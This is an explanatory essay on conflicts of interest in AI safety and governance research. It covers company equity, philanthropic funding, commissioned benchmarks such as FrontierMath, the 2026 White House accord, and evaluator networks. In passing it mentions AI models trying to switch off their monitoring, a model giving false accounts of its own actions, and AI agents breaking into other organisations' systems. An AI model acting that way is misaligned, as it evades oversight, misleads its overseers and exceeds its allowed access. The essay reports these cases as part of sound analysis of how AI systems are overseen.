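# Conflicts of interest in AI safety and governance research, and how to find independent researchers

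## What a conflict of interest is and who studies AI risk

AI safety research studies how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. AI governance research deals with the laws, standards and institutions that might keep such systems under control. Many people in both fields work for frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Others depend on grants from people who have invested in those companies, need a company's permission to examine a model before its release, or may want a job at one later. Legislators, journalists and the public mostly cannot check the findings themselves, so they have to decide how far to trust researchers who stand to gain or lose from them. Medicine has dealt with this problem for decades, because drug companies pay for much of the research on their own drugs, and much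 of the vocabulary for discussing conflicts of interest comes from that field.

### What counts as a conflict

Medicine's working definition of a conflict of interest comes from the political theorist Dennis Thompson's *Understanding financial conflicts of interest* (1993), an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. He defines it as a set of conditions in which professional judgment about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest" (quoted in Steinbrook, *Medical Journals, the News Media and Conflict of Interest*, 2004). The primary interest is what the role exists to serve, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of a study. The secondary interest is anything else the professional stands to gain or lose, such as money, which is Thompson's example.

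In 2009 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine, part of the National Academies, changed Thompson's wording. Its *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict as circumstances that create a risk of undue influence, where Thompson had written of a tendency. Under this definition, a person has a conflict as soon as the circumstances exist, even if their judgment is perfectly sound. For example, an engineer at an outside testing firm may have to find out whether a new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Her primary interest is getting the right answer. If the model's developer is also her firm's biggest customer, she has a conflict of interest, however scrupulous she is.

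The committee regards most secondary interests as legitimate and, within limits, desirable. Its list includes professional advancement, recognition and favours to friends or students. Policies concentrate on money because it is easier to measure and to regulate fairly, and the committee does not think money corrupts people more than other interests do. It adds that medical companies influence people mainly through money, since they cannot give professional rewards such as scientific prizes. That reason applies less well to AI, where a company can offer a researcher an early look at an unreleased model. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, had a broader policy that covered close friends, romantic partners, mentors and former employers as well as financial interests.

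People told they have a conflict often answer that money would never sway them. The committee replies that outsiders cannot reliably read motives, and that trying seriously would require an intrusive inquiry into every case. Another common answer is that critics should judge the work and ignore the finances. The committee replies that most people who rely on a finding cannot judge it, and that those who can may be too late to prevent the damage. This second argument for ignoring finances is probably stronger in AI than in medicine, because another laboratory can in principle rerun a test on the same model without waiting years for patients to fall ill. But the rerun may need a near-identical version of the model and full records of the original prompts and scoring. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI companies, admits that these are often hard to get.

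Bias is one of three other things often called a conflict of interest. It means skewed judgment, and people with no stake in the outcome can have it. For example, a tester who is sure that language models are overrated may give up after five failed attempts to draw out a dangerous ability and report that the model lacks it. The Online Ethics Center's *Topics* page on conflicts of interest points out that unintentional bias can be a worse threat than deliberate misconduct, because the biased person does not notice it.

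Misconduct is a breach of professional rules. For example, an evaluator might run a test twenty times, delete the six runs in which the model tried to switch off its monitoring, and report only the other fourteen. The committee says that once a stake has distorted a result, the case has become mainly a different kind of offence and needs different procedures.

Researchers may disagree for reasons unrelated to their interests. Two researchers with no ties to any company can read the same transcript of a model giving a false account of its own actions and disagree about whether the model was deceptive or confused. A company employee who joins the argument has a conflict of interest but may still be right.

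### How severe a conflict is

Conflicts come in degrees, and the committee measures them with two tests: how likely undue influence is, and how much harm it would do.

The likelihood rises with the value of the secondary interest, which the committee would generally compare with the usual income in the profession. It also rises with the length and closeness of the relationship, so a seat on a company's advisory board raises it more than a fee for one talk. A third factor is how much discretion a person has to make decisions that others will not see. The lead investigator of a drug trial, who decides which patients to admit and how to classify side effects, has much more discretion than a laboratory technician. The committee also cites social science research suggesting that even gifts of little value may influence decisions, even when the recipient is unaware of it.

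The harm depends on how important the primary interest is, how many people the decision affects, and how much accountability there is. Independent review by colleagues lowers the danger if the reviewers have no conflicts of their own. These factors can't be reduced to a number, and the committee calls the assessment a matter of judgment in a particular situation. It accepts that the benefits of a relationship can outweigh the risk. For instance, a scientist who holds the patent on a discovery may be the only person who can administer it safely in an early trial.

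### Independence in fact and in appearance

Accountants instead ask what makes someone's judgment independent. A rule from the Securities and Exchange Commission (2021), the US securities regulator, requires company auditors to be independent of their clients "both in fact and in appearance". Auditors are independent in fact if they are free from undue influence, and independent in appearance if a reasonable, informed outsider would also see them as free from it. For the Commission, that outsider is an investor who knows all the relevant circumstances. An auditor fails the test if such an investor would conclude that the auditor cannot judge impartially, even if the auditor actually can.

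IFAC's *Exploring the IESBA Code*, a guide to the international code of ethics for accountants, lists five threats to independence: self-interest, self-review, advocacy, familiarity and intimidation. Self-review is easy to overlook in AI. Some outside experts design tests for a company's internal use, which the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation. If the same experts later certify that the company's testing was sound, they are reviewing their own work, even if they charged nothing. For intimidation, IFAC gives the example of a chief executive who threatens to fire the auditors if they take extra time over suspicious transactions. An AI company can apply similar pressure because it controls access to the model.

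The Institute of Medicine committee objected to contrasting "actual" with "perceived" conflicts. It argued that the contrast suggests no conflict is real until somebody gives way to it, and invites accusations from people who know little about the case. The accountants' test largely answers the second objection, because its imaginary observer has to know the facts. Both professions also have the same practical reason to care about what outsiders can see, since even a correct finding may fail to persuade anyone if it comes from someone with an obvious stake. This matters for safety research because its findings are of little use if nobody believes them.

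### Who produces the research, and who pays

Six kinds of organisation produce most of the research on AI risk.

| Who | What they mainly produce | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Company safety teams | Tests of their own models, risk reports, technical research | The company's revenue and its investors |
| Outside evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research | Tests of other people's models, reviews of safety claims | Donations, and in some cases fees from developers |
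| Government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute | Tests, measurement methods, advice to ministers | Taxpayers |
| Universities | Academic papers, benchmarks, training of researchers | Public grants, endowments, foundations, company gifts |
| Think tanks and advocacy groups | Policy proposals, criticism of proposals | Foundations, individual donors, some companies |
| Forecasters | Estimates of how fast AI will advance and what will follow | Mostly philanthropy, with some paid commissions |

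The company teams have the best view of the models and the most obvious conflict of interest. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, complained at a university workshop that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. The companies respond through the Frontier Model Forum that their own staff know the systems deeply and that outsiders can complement this work but not replace it, an argument that serves their interests but has a good deal of truth in it.

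Government institutes don't hold shares in AI companies, but they answer to governments. Ten members, including Britain, the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) gives building trust and supporting "confident adoption" of AI as reasons for the members' work. An institute that has to encourage adoption and also report dangers may have what the Institute of Medicine committee calls a conflict of obligation, because either duty could be considered primary. Rules about shareholdings don't address this kind of conflict.

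Philanthropy pays for a large part of the rest. Open Philanthropy listed both forecasting and the risks of advanced AI among its areas of grantmaking, so a forecaster and an evaluator who appear to confirm each other's views may have the same funder. It said that many of its staff had close personal ties to the organisations and communities that benefited from its grants, and that such ties give staff useful information. That is true in any small field and is one reason the ties persist.

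### Four jobs in which a conflict matters

A stake in the result matters most where the work leaves room for judgment, as research on AI risk often does. People who test models choose the tasks, how hard to push the model and when to stop. The Institute of Medicine committee observed that standard methods leave less room for improper influence. The Frontier Model Forum reports that AI lacks technical standards for testing the most dangerous capabilities, which makes results hard to compare. It describes a developer who finds that a model falls just below the threshold for dangerous ability in autonomous AI research. With a result that close, even a slight, unconscious preference could affect whether the developer places the model above or below the threshold.

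*Reviewing safety claims* means reading a developer's argument that a model is safe enough and checking whether the evidence supports it. The Forum lists the usual faults: developers treat a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, select the data that suit them, or rest a conclusion on untested assumptions. The Forum also concedes that reviewers differ in how they apply such criteria. Rerunning the experiments cannot settle how much doubt is tolerable, so much of the judgment depends on the reviewer's disposition.

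In *forecasting*, a bad judgment may not be discovered until years later, after governments have acted on it. It is also hard to say which way a stake would bias a forecast. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) relays a Reuters account of Anthropic's leaked share prospectus, in which the company laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A prediction of very powerful AI can both raise a share price and alarm the public, so a shareholder may lean towards dramatic forecasts, and so may a researcher whose donors give because they fear a catastrophe.

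*Advising on rules* has the widest reach. In medicine, the committee singled out practice guidelines, which can affect millions of patients. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* describes the designs now being proposed to lawmakers: audits of particular uses, private bodies that certify models, a single testing organisation, government approval before release, and assessors who work inside the companies. The Center warns that a poor design could "do more to protect AI companies than people". It cites a 2021 New York City law on AI hiring tools, under which audits appear to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Company staff who advise on such designs have an obvious stake in them, and so do evaluators, who would gain customers if evaluation became compulsory.

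### The White House accord of September 2026

All this became more pressing in 2026, when the leading American companies promised to let outsiders check them. On 29 September President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI; later reports list Musk's SpaceX in xAI's place. Under the accord a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

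- internal controls that monitor what the models can do and how they behave, in training and in use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes the problems

The accord created no new legal duty, though its text leaves open the possibility of later laws or regulations. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu described it as industry self-regulation and reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

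The signing followed a series of incidents in which AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, broke into other organisations' systems. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters report, 73% of respondents in a September poll worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. The same report shows that the government side also has ties to the industry. AI executives and investors were among the largest individual donors in 2025 to a political committee aligned with the president. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who signed the accord for the company, gave the committee $25 million together with his wife.

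*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in December each of the six companies agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. The companies are to set minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and they aim to have an independent board committee hold a first compliance review by the same day. The pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

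A company can meet the December deadline with an external auditor who fails the accountants' test of independence. It may also have few candidates to choose from. In August 2025 the Frontier Model Forum wrote that few organisations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments, and that few people combined skill in testing models with deep knowledge of a field such as biosecurity. Their number may have grown since, but six companies are now looking for auditors in the same month.

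## Financial ties: shares, salaries, grants and free computing

How much a financial tie to an AI company matters depends largely on what an unwelcome finding would cost the researcher.

### Shares and salaries

Frontier AI companies pay their staff partly in equity, which usually vests in instalments over several years. Employees lose money if the company's value falls, and they give up the remaining instalments if they resign.

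The philosopher Joe Carlsmith started a long public argument about financial ties when he left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in late 2025. He had worked at Open Philanthropy since 2019 and had led a team studying how much danger advanced AI might pose. He moved to Anthropic to help design the character and values of its model, Claude. In an essay about the move, he wrote that the technology Anthropic and its rivals are building has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He also wrote that he would try to stay financially comfortable with leaving or with his Anthropic shares losing value, but that some risk of distorted incentives remained.

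A reader asked why he felt comfortable taking the shares at all. The reader argued that someone whose job includes evaluating a model's character should first make sure they won't lose a huge sum by finding the model unsafe. Ideally they would also sell their shares in other AI companies, though the reader admitted this is hard when AI makes up so much of the stock market.

Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real, above all for the company's leaders, who have the most shares and the most influence. Refusing equity would remove much of it, but he did not want to turn down that much money casually. He could give some of it away, and he wanted security and the means to fund his own projects and help his family. He decided to accept the shares for now and give them up later if his role or the situation called for it. He added that a cash salary can also bias people, since an employee who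 makes trouble may lose it.

One commenter put Anthropic's salary offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000 a year. Open Philanthropy's 2023 tax return showed about $184,000 for its fifth-highest-paid employee. The comparison is rough because Open Philanthropy also employed people through a company that files no such return.

Carlsmith also asked what the general rule should be. If only safety staff had to renounce their shares, they would take a very large pay cut, and researchers who care about money might move to teams that make the models more capable. This is a good objection to relying on personal sacrifice, but not to paying safety staff the same total in cash, an option he also raised.

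Another Anthropic employee gave a stronger defence, saying they had never noticed their shares influencing them when they argued inside the company for things that would cost it money. To this employee, friends, colleagues and a secure, prestigious job seemed to distort judgment far more. A critic replied that people do not notice everything that sways them, which the Institute of Medicine committee also concluded from research on small gifts. The employee conceded that outsiders had little reason to be convinced. The employee may well be right about friends and colleagues, but that is a poor reason to add a financial stake to the social one.

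Some participants thought owning shares could make a warning more credible, because the person giving it stands to lose money. That could work inside a company, where colleagues own the same shares and know what a delay costs, but it works badly outside, where many people already suspect that companies talk about human extinction because it is good for business.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust with the power to elect a majority of its board. The company intends the trustees to be "financially disinterested". The same reasoning seems to apply to an employee who advises on whether a model is safe to release.

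In an invented example, a safety employee earns a salary of $300,000 and owns 20,000 shares worth $80 each, or $1.6 million. The share price will fall by 6% if she recommends three more months of testing, and by 70% if she persuades the company to stop building frontier models. She is also thinking of pledging a quarter of her shares to charity, which the company would match share for share.

| | Three-month delay (price falls 6%) | Company stops (price falls 70%) |
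|---|---|---|
| Her own loss without a pledge | $96,000 | $1,120,000 |
| Her own loss with the pledge | $72,000 | $840,000 |
| Loss to her chosen charities with the pledge | $48,000 | $560,000 |

Without a pledge, the delay would cost her about a third of a year's salary, and she might get it back once the model came out. Stopping would cost her almost four years' salary. The pledge reduces her own loss but raises the total at stake, because the matching shares fall in value too. If her advice changed the chance of a delay by only ten percentage points, giving it would cost her less than $10,000 in expectation. She also has some financial reason to be cautious, since a disaster could hurt the share price much more than a delay would. But shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, however much harm a disaster does to everyone else.

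### From early investors to research groups

Most research groups outside the companies don't pay their staff in AI shares, but many depend on funders who have owned such shares. The largest source of money is the fortune Dustin Moskovitz made as a co-founder of Facebook. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, have given away more than $5 billion through their foundation, Good Ventures, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Good Ventures has no staff. Coefficient Giving, which the couple co-founded, finds and investigates the foundation's grants. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to causes that include global health, animal welfare and AI safety. Most of its money has come from the couple, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon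 Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

Moskovitz was also one of Anthropic's earliest investors and attended its board meetings as a non-voting observer. A New York Times article quoted by Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, calls him the biggest funder of nonprofits devoted to AI safety. His share of the funding is less certain. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a critical newsletter article, puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants since 2017 at about $336 million, or 30–40% of all tracked funding in the field. But it later gives the same sum as Coefficient Giving's grants to all causes, which is far too low, so its figures may be unreliable.

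This kind of income can be uneven. Revenue at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping untrustworthy AI models under control, fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, while it spent $2.9 million, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. The fall may be partly due to bookkeeping, since American charities often record a multi-year grant all at once. By September 2026 Redwood was running on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Redwood was one of two organisations that OpenAI called in after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Redwood was therefore examining OpenAI with money from a backer of OpenAI's rival. Such a tie could bias a reviewer towards harshness as easily as towards leniency.

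A refusal from the main funder can force a small group to close. The founder of Coordinal Research, which built tools for safety researchers, wrote in May 2026 that the field has "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". Coefficient Giving had turned down his request for $1 million, so he is not a neutral source, but other groups in the field also have few alternative funders.

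### Holden Karnofsky and the rules for grantmakers

Holden Karnofsky has ties to both the main funder and one of the main companies. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, later led it, and is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei and that her brother Dario worked at OpenAI. Karnofsky has since said publicly that he has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife.

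When Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in 2024 to work on AI policy, he said the organization would benefit from less ambiguity about his role in its funding decisions. A critic thought his new job might make things worse, because few people would lose more money if governments paused AI development. Karnofsky replied that his wife's Anthropic shares were hers to sell and carried important voting rights. He also argued that selling them would change little, since he could not claim to be impartial while married to the company's president. He said he would pause AI development worldwide if it were up to him, and that nearly everything he advocated would lower the value of the shares if it had any effect. In January 2025 he joined Anthropic's technical staff.

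He is right that selling the shares would leave his strongest tie, his marriage, in place. His point about voting rights may be weaker than it was. According to Anthropic's filing, the founders now control the company's ordinary votes through a single special share, which carries 50.1% of those votes and no right to profits, so they could sell much of their other stock without losing that control.

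*Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that Karnofsky's job at Anthropic has influenced Coefficient Giving's grants, but claims that no mechanism exists to prevent it. That claim overlooks some safeguards. Under Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, staff who investigate grants must list their personal and financial ties and update the list at least once a year. The legal team can then bring in an independent reviewer or take the person off the grant. Staff also may not trade in companies on a restricted list. But outsiders can't see who has declared what, and the published summary covers the interests of staff but has no rule about the investments of the people who supply the money.

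### What the share listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Each of its seven co-founders owned about 240 million shares before the listing, according to *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. Pollard values that 80% at $112 billion at the offer price, which would leave each founder with about $4 billion. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, and it matches employees' share donations with its own shares.

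Since Anthropic's listing, anyone who owns the stock or hopes to receive some can watch a public price, rather than relying on private sales and funding rounds. A safety researcher can see within minutes how investors react to a delayed release. Many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so they could not avoid losses on those shares if the price fell before then. Even those who can sell may choose not to. Before the listing, many staff thought the company was undervalued, and would-be buyers were struggling to find sellers, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*.

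Alexander Berger, who heads Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Stan describes this figure as a modelled projection, and much of the money would go to causes other than AI. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy quoted by Pollard, notes that few technology executives have managed to give away most of their fortunes. Berger does not expect Coefficient Giving to dominate the new giving.

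Stan concludes that the budget for independent scrutiny of frontier AI is becoming tied to AI companies' valuations and will rise and fall with their share prices. This is more a forecast than a description, because most of the grants so far came from the couple's Facebook fortune. No outsider knows what will happen to their Anthropic stake, which they have moved into a nonprofit that their spokesman declined to name.

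### Whether money promised to charity still creates a conflict

Moskovitz and Tuna made that transfer in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally from selling the stock. Their case supports a common defence of these arrangements, that wealth already committed to charity cannot enrich the donor. On the day of the listing, Moskovitz told the New York Times that AI was moving too fast and that Anthropic and its rivals should "slow down and stop racing", which does not sound like an investor protecting his holding.

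The defence is strongest for a completed transfer like theirs. It is weaker for the Anthropic founders, who have only promised to give and will keep a fifth of their shares. It also overlooks how strongly generous people want to fund the causes they care about. The Anthropic employee who defended keeping equity had signed a binding pledge to give half of it away, and admitted that pledged money still biases the donor, because a more valuable company means more money for those causes. The employee added that giving up the shares would barely help, since colleagues had pledged far larger sums to similar causes. If that is right, even a researcher who owns no shares may want the company to prosper for the sake of those causes.

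Donors' good motives don't remove the conflict of interest for the groups they fund. Suppose a research group gets half its income from a fixed number of donated Anthropic shares each year. If it published a finding that halved the share price, it would lose a quarter of its income, putting its staff's salaries at risk, even if every donor admired the work.

*Who Funds the Watchdogs* summarises a March 2026 essay that describes a slower effect. Even without anyone planning it, Anthropic's employees are likely to donate to groups whose work fits with the company's continued operation rather than to groups that want it to stop. The author accepted that governments and other foundations might dilute the effect, and proposed ways to check the theory, though it is too early to tell whether it is right. If it is, within five years Anthropic wealth should supply more than 40% of the funding for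 AI safety nonprofits, and groups that have called for binding limits on AI companies should have grown more slowly than the rest.

It is hard to tell whether SaferAI, which scores companies on their safety practices, is influenced by its ties to Anthropic. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that SaferAI's main funder is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, and that an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board. SaferAI consistently ranks Anthropic first, but it has also lowered the company's score from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. Both results may be correct. Tallinn has said his policy is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. One critic told him that an investment looks like an endorsement and can make it socially harder to criticise the company later.

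Research groups can look for donors outside the usual circle, as METR did when it turned to the Pew Charitable Trusts and others. But those donors may also own shares in AI companies. The Ford Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Nathan Cummings Foundation together paid $7.5 million for Anthropic shares that the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX had owned, according to ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat*. The shares were a tiny part of the company, and a foundation of Ford's size hardly depends on them.

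Dependence on donors who fear a catastrophe can also push findings in the opposite direction, so a grantee may feel pressure both to find AI dangerous in general and to avoid ruining one particular AI company.

### Donations from company staff

Transluce, a nonprofit that tests AI models and investigates incidents, publishes how much of its money comes from people at AI companies. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 6% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32% from those of Anthropic employees, all as unrestricted donations. Transluce received nothing directly from the companies, and by November 2026 it had carried out no paid evaluations.

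Unrestricted gifts give donors no say over a particular report, and Transluce's policy forbids any funding that would grant editorial control. Transluce owns no shares in AI developers and bars people with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems. Still, the group would have lost nearly a third of its 2025 revenue if Anthropic's employees had stopped giving. That risk is greater if the money came from one large donor than from many small ones, who are unlikely to all take offence at the same report. The policy does not require Transluce to publish the number of donors.

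The 38% total probably understates how much of Transluce's money depends on the industry. The policy counts donors only if they worked for a developer when they gave, so it would exclude a gift from someone who had resigned a month earlier. It would also exclude a grant from a foundation that had sold AI shares to fund it. Anthropic's matching scheme further complicates the count, because a single donation may now include shares from both an employee and the company. Still, these figures let readers judge Transluce's position far better than that of a group that publishes none.

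### Free computing and commissioned work

AI companies usually charge for their models by the amount of text they process and produce, and researchers may have to run a model thousands of times to test it properly. In an invented example, an evaluator who has a model attempt 500 tasks twenty times each, at $3 per attempt, spends $30,000 on a single round. Companies therefore often give researchers credits, a prepaid allowance for using their models.

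Computing credits are a weaker personal inducement than a fee because researchers can't spend them on personal expenses, but they can still influence research. A group with free access to one company's models has a reason to study those models rather than a competitor's, and it may worry that the company won't renew the credits after an embarrassing result. Transluce allows itself to accept credits and promises to disclose them in any publication for which it used them.

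A company can also commission research. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing models. Forecasters use scores on such tests to judge how fast AI is improving. Epoch did not mention that OpenAI had paid for the work. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the problems. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper acknowledging OpenAI's support.

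In January 2025 an Epoch contractor complained on an internet forum that many of the mathematicians who had written the problems did not know OpenAI was involved. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied that its contract had prevented it from revealing the partnership until around the launch of o3. Epoch had told some of the mathematicians that an AI lab was paying, but not systematically, and it had not named the lab. He called this a mistake. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions, and had agreed only verbally not to train its models on them.

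Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke that agreement. But a company with the answers to a test can gain from them without training on them, for instance by using the scores to choose between versions of a model. Because of the secrecy, the mathematicians also couldn't choose whether to help an AI company measure its products, and some might have refused.

Epoch then published a fuller account, explaining that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch set aside 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive, and promised to be open with future contributors about funding and access to the data. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 itself in April 2025, the model solved about 10% of the problems. The difference from OpenAI's result has innocent explanations. OpenAI had tested an earlier version of the model on a different selection of problems, probably with more computing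 power.

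## Career, reputation, belief and loyalty to an institution

A researcher who owns no AI shares and takes no money from AI companies or their investors may still have a lot to lose from an unwelcome finding, such as a future job, a friendship or a reputation for being right.

### Stakes other than money

*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, reports that a doctoral student in computer science earns, on average, about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. A student who hopes to join such a company has a reason to please it years before it offers her anything. She is unlikely to falsify a result, but she may choose a topic that the company's researchers like and drop one that would embarrass them. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer about a similar effect inside the company. Policy, communications and legal staff combed through drafts,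 and researchers saw little point in starting a paper they expected the company to block. Readers cannot detect this bias by checking published papers, because it stops some papers from being written. Someone who hopes for a job at a foundation that worries about AI has the opposite incentive, and may avoid topics that could make the danger look small.

The effect of friendship is easier to predict, because people generally help their friends and harm their enemies, as Bero and Grundy (2016) observe in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*. Transformer reports that few safety researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area lack close friends or romantic partners in their own office or at a frontier company. Suppose a reviewer finds a gap in a safety argument that her former flatmate wrote. She would ask a stranger for more evidence, but she may let this gap pass because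 she knows how careful her flatmate is.

Public predictions give people a stake in being proved right. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) describes an extreme case from the 1960s and 1970s, when psychologists tried to teach language to apes. Success might have brought a Nobel Prize. Francine Patterson, who raised the gorilla Koko, called herself Koko's "mother", and collaborators regularly accused her of reading too much into the animal's signs. Herb Terrace of Columbia University began with similar hopes and imagined taking his chimpanzee, Nim, to Africa as an interpreter. He gave up those hopes only after hours of video and a statistical analysis of Nim's signs showed that the trainers had been prompting Nim without knowing it. After he published this, funders abandoned the field.

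Researchers also tend to favour the kind of work they are good at. Many people in AI safety work on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Dan Hendrycks calls the enthusiasm for it "misguided" and attributes it to the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers. He directs a research organisation himself, the Center for AI Safety, so he may have preferences of his own. A critic on an internet forum argued more broadly that many safety researchers enjoy machine learning and conclude that more machine learning research is the best way to make AI safe. A pause in AI development would end much of that work, so they have a reason to oppose one.

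Institutions need to stay relevant. A government institute that won its budget by warning about AI-assisted attacks would find it awkward to report that the threat was small. An outside evaluator stays relevant only as long as companies give it access. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that independent evaluation relies on the goodwill of a few companies, which exposes it to "industry and ideological capture". Staff may go along with these pressures out of loyalty. An evaluator who believes her organisation makes the world safer may withhold a criticism that would end its access, and feel she is doing her duty.

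### A map of the evaluators' connections

On 28 November 2026 the computational social scientist Joe Bak-Coleman published an interactive map of such connections in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*. He looked at the AI Evaluator Forum, twelve organisations that had just published a letter urging companies to rely on "meaningfully independent" evaluators. The forum's standard, AEF-1, covers access to models, pay that depends on results, and recusal, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026).

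Bak-Coleman traced staff and money between the forum's members, AI companies, and charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who runs the forum member Guidelight. Hedley advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, held a fellowship at a Georgetown University centre, directed the AI programme at the funder Longview Philanthropy, and co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute. Another is Rajiv Dattani, a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, who was also a founding adviser to Transluce. With a few exceptions, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology, Bak-Coleman found the same pattern, in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities help to create evaluators, and staff move between all three.

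He then applied a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail of a staff member's ties would trust the assessment materially less. He asked readers to imagine that the companies were BP and Shell and that a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" paid for the evaluators. He expected people to reply that some investors had given their shares away and some former employees had sold theirs. He wrote that he objected to the structure, not to anyone's intentions.

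A map like this is most useful for spotting evaluators who agree with one another and share a funder, because the shared funder makes their agreement weaker evidence. But a job that someone left five years ago can look much the same on the map as a current grant, and the map doesn't show whether a former employee feels loyal to the company or left in disgust. Most experienced people in a small field have worked with one another, so readers would need similar maps of other professions to know whether this one is unusually interconnected.

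Bak-Coleman says the map is far from exhaustive and that he used AI extensively to build it, so a tie may exist even where the map shows no line. He also calls the idea that AI is about to destroy humanity a "crank" claim. Readers can check each link against its source, but his opinion may have influenced which links he looked for.

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* is more systematic. It uses 75 system cards, the documents that companies publish about their models, to match 519 evaluations to the organisations that ran them and to their funders. The companies ran 68% of the evaluations themselves. A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources funded the outside work, and the funding was significantly more concentrated than chance would produce. This supports Bak-Coleman's picture of a narrow funding base, although the paper too can include only disclosed ties.

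### The charge of insularity

Critics make a related complaint about AI safety as a whole, that its members train, fund, publish and befriend one another. Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, calls the field a "parallel universe for knowledge creation". A small circle of donors funds the programmes that train newcomers. Researchers often publish on LessWrong, an internet forum, or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, where new members must first win existing members' trust. Some also live with and date people from the same community. Transformer warns that people in such a setting may mistake groupthink for truth.

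Members give several reasons for working this way. Universities did not want them at first, and David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says most academics dismissed the field as "very fringe" until recently. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, complains that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compares to three years in other fields. Peer review in computer science is also often poor, and some overworked reviewers hand the job to ChatGPT. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was recruiting for a new team, said it was much easier to take on people he already knew than to vet strangers.

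Krueger has also collected less flattering reasons. Researchers outside universities told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write machine learning papers, and that they were too busy to write them and nobody wanted to.

The argument from speed is the best of these, but it is partly circular. People skip outside review because they expect extremely powerful AI within a few years, and outsiders would want to review that expectation too.

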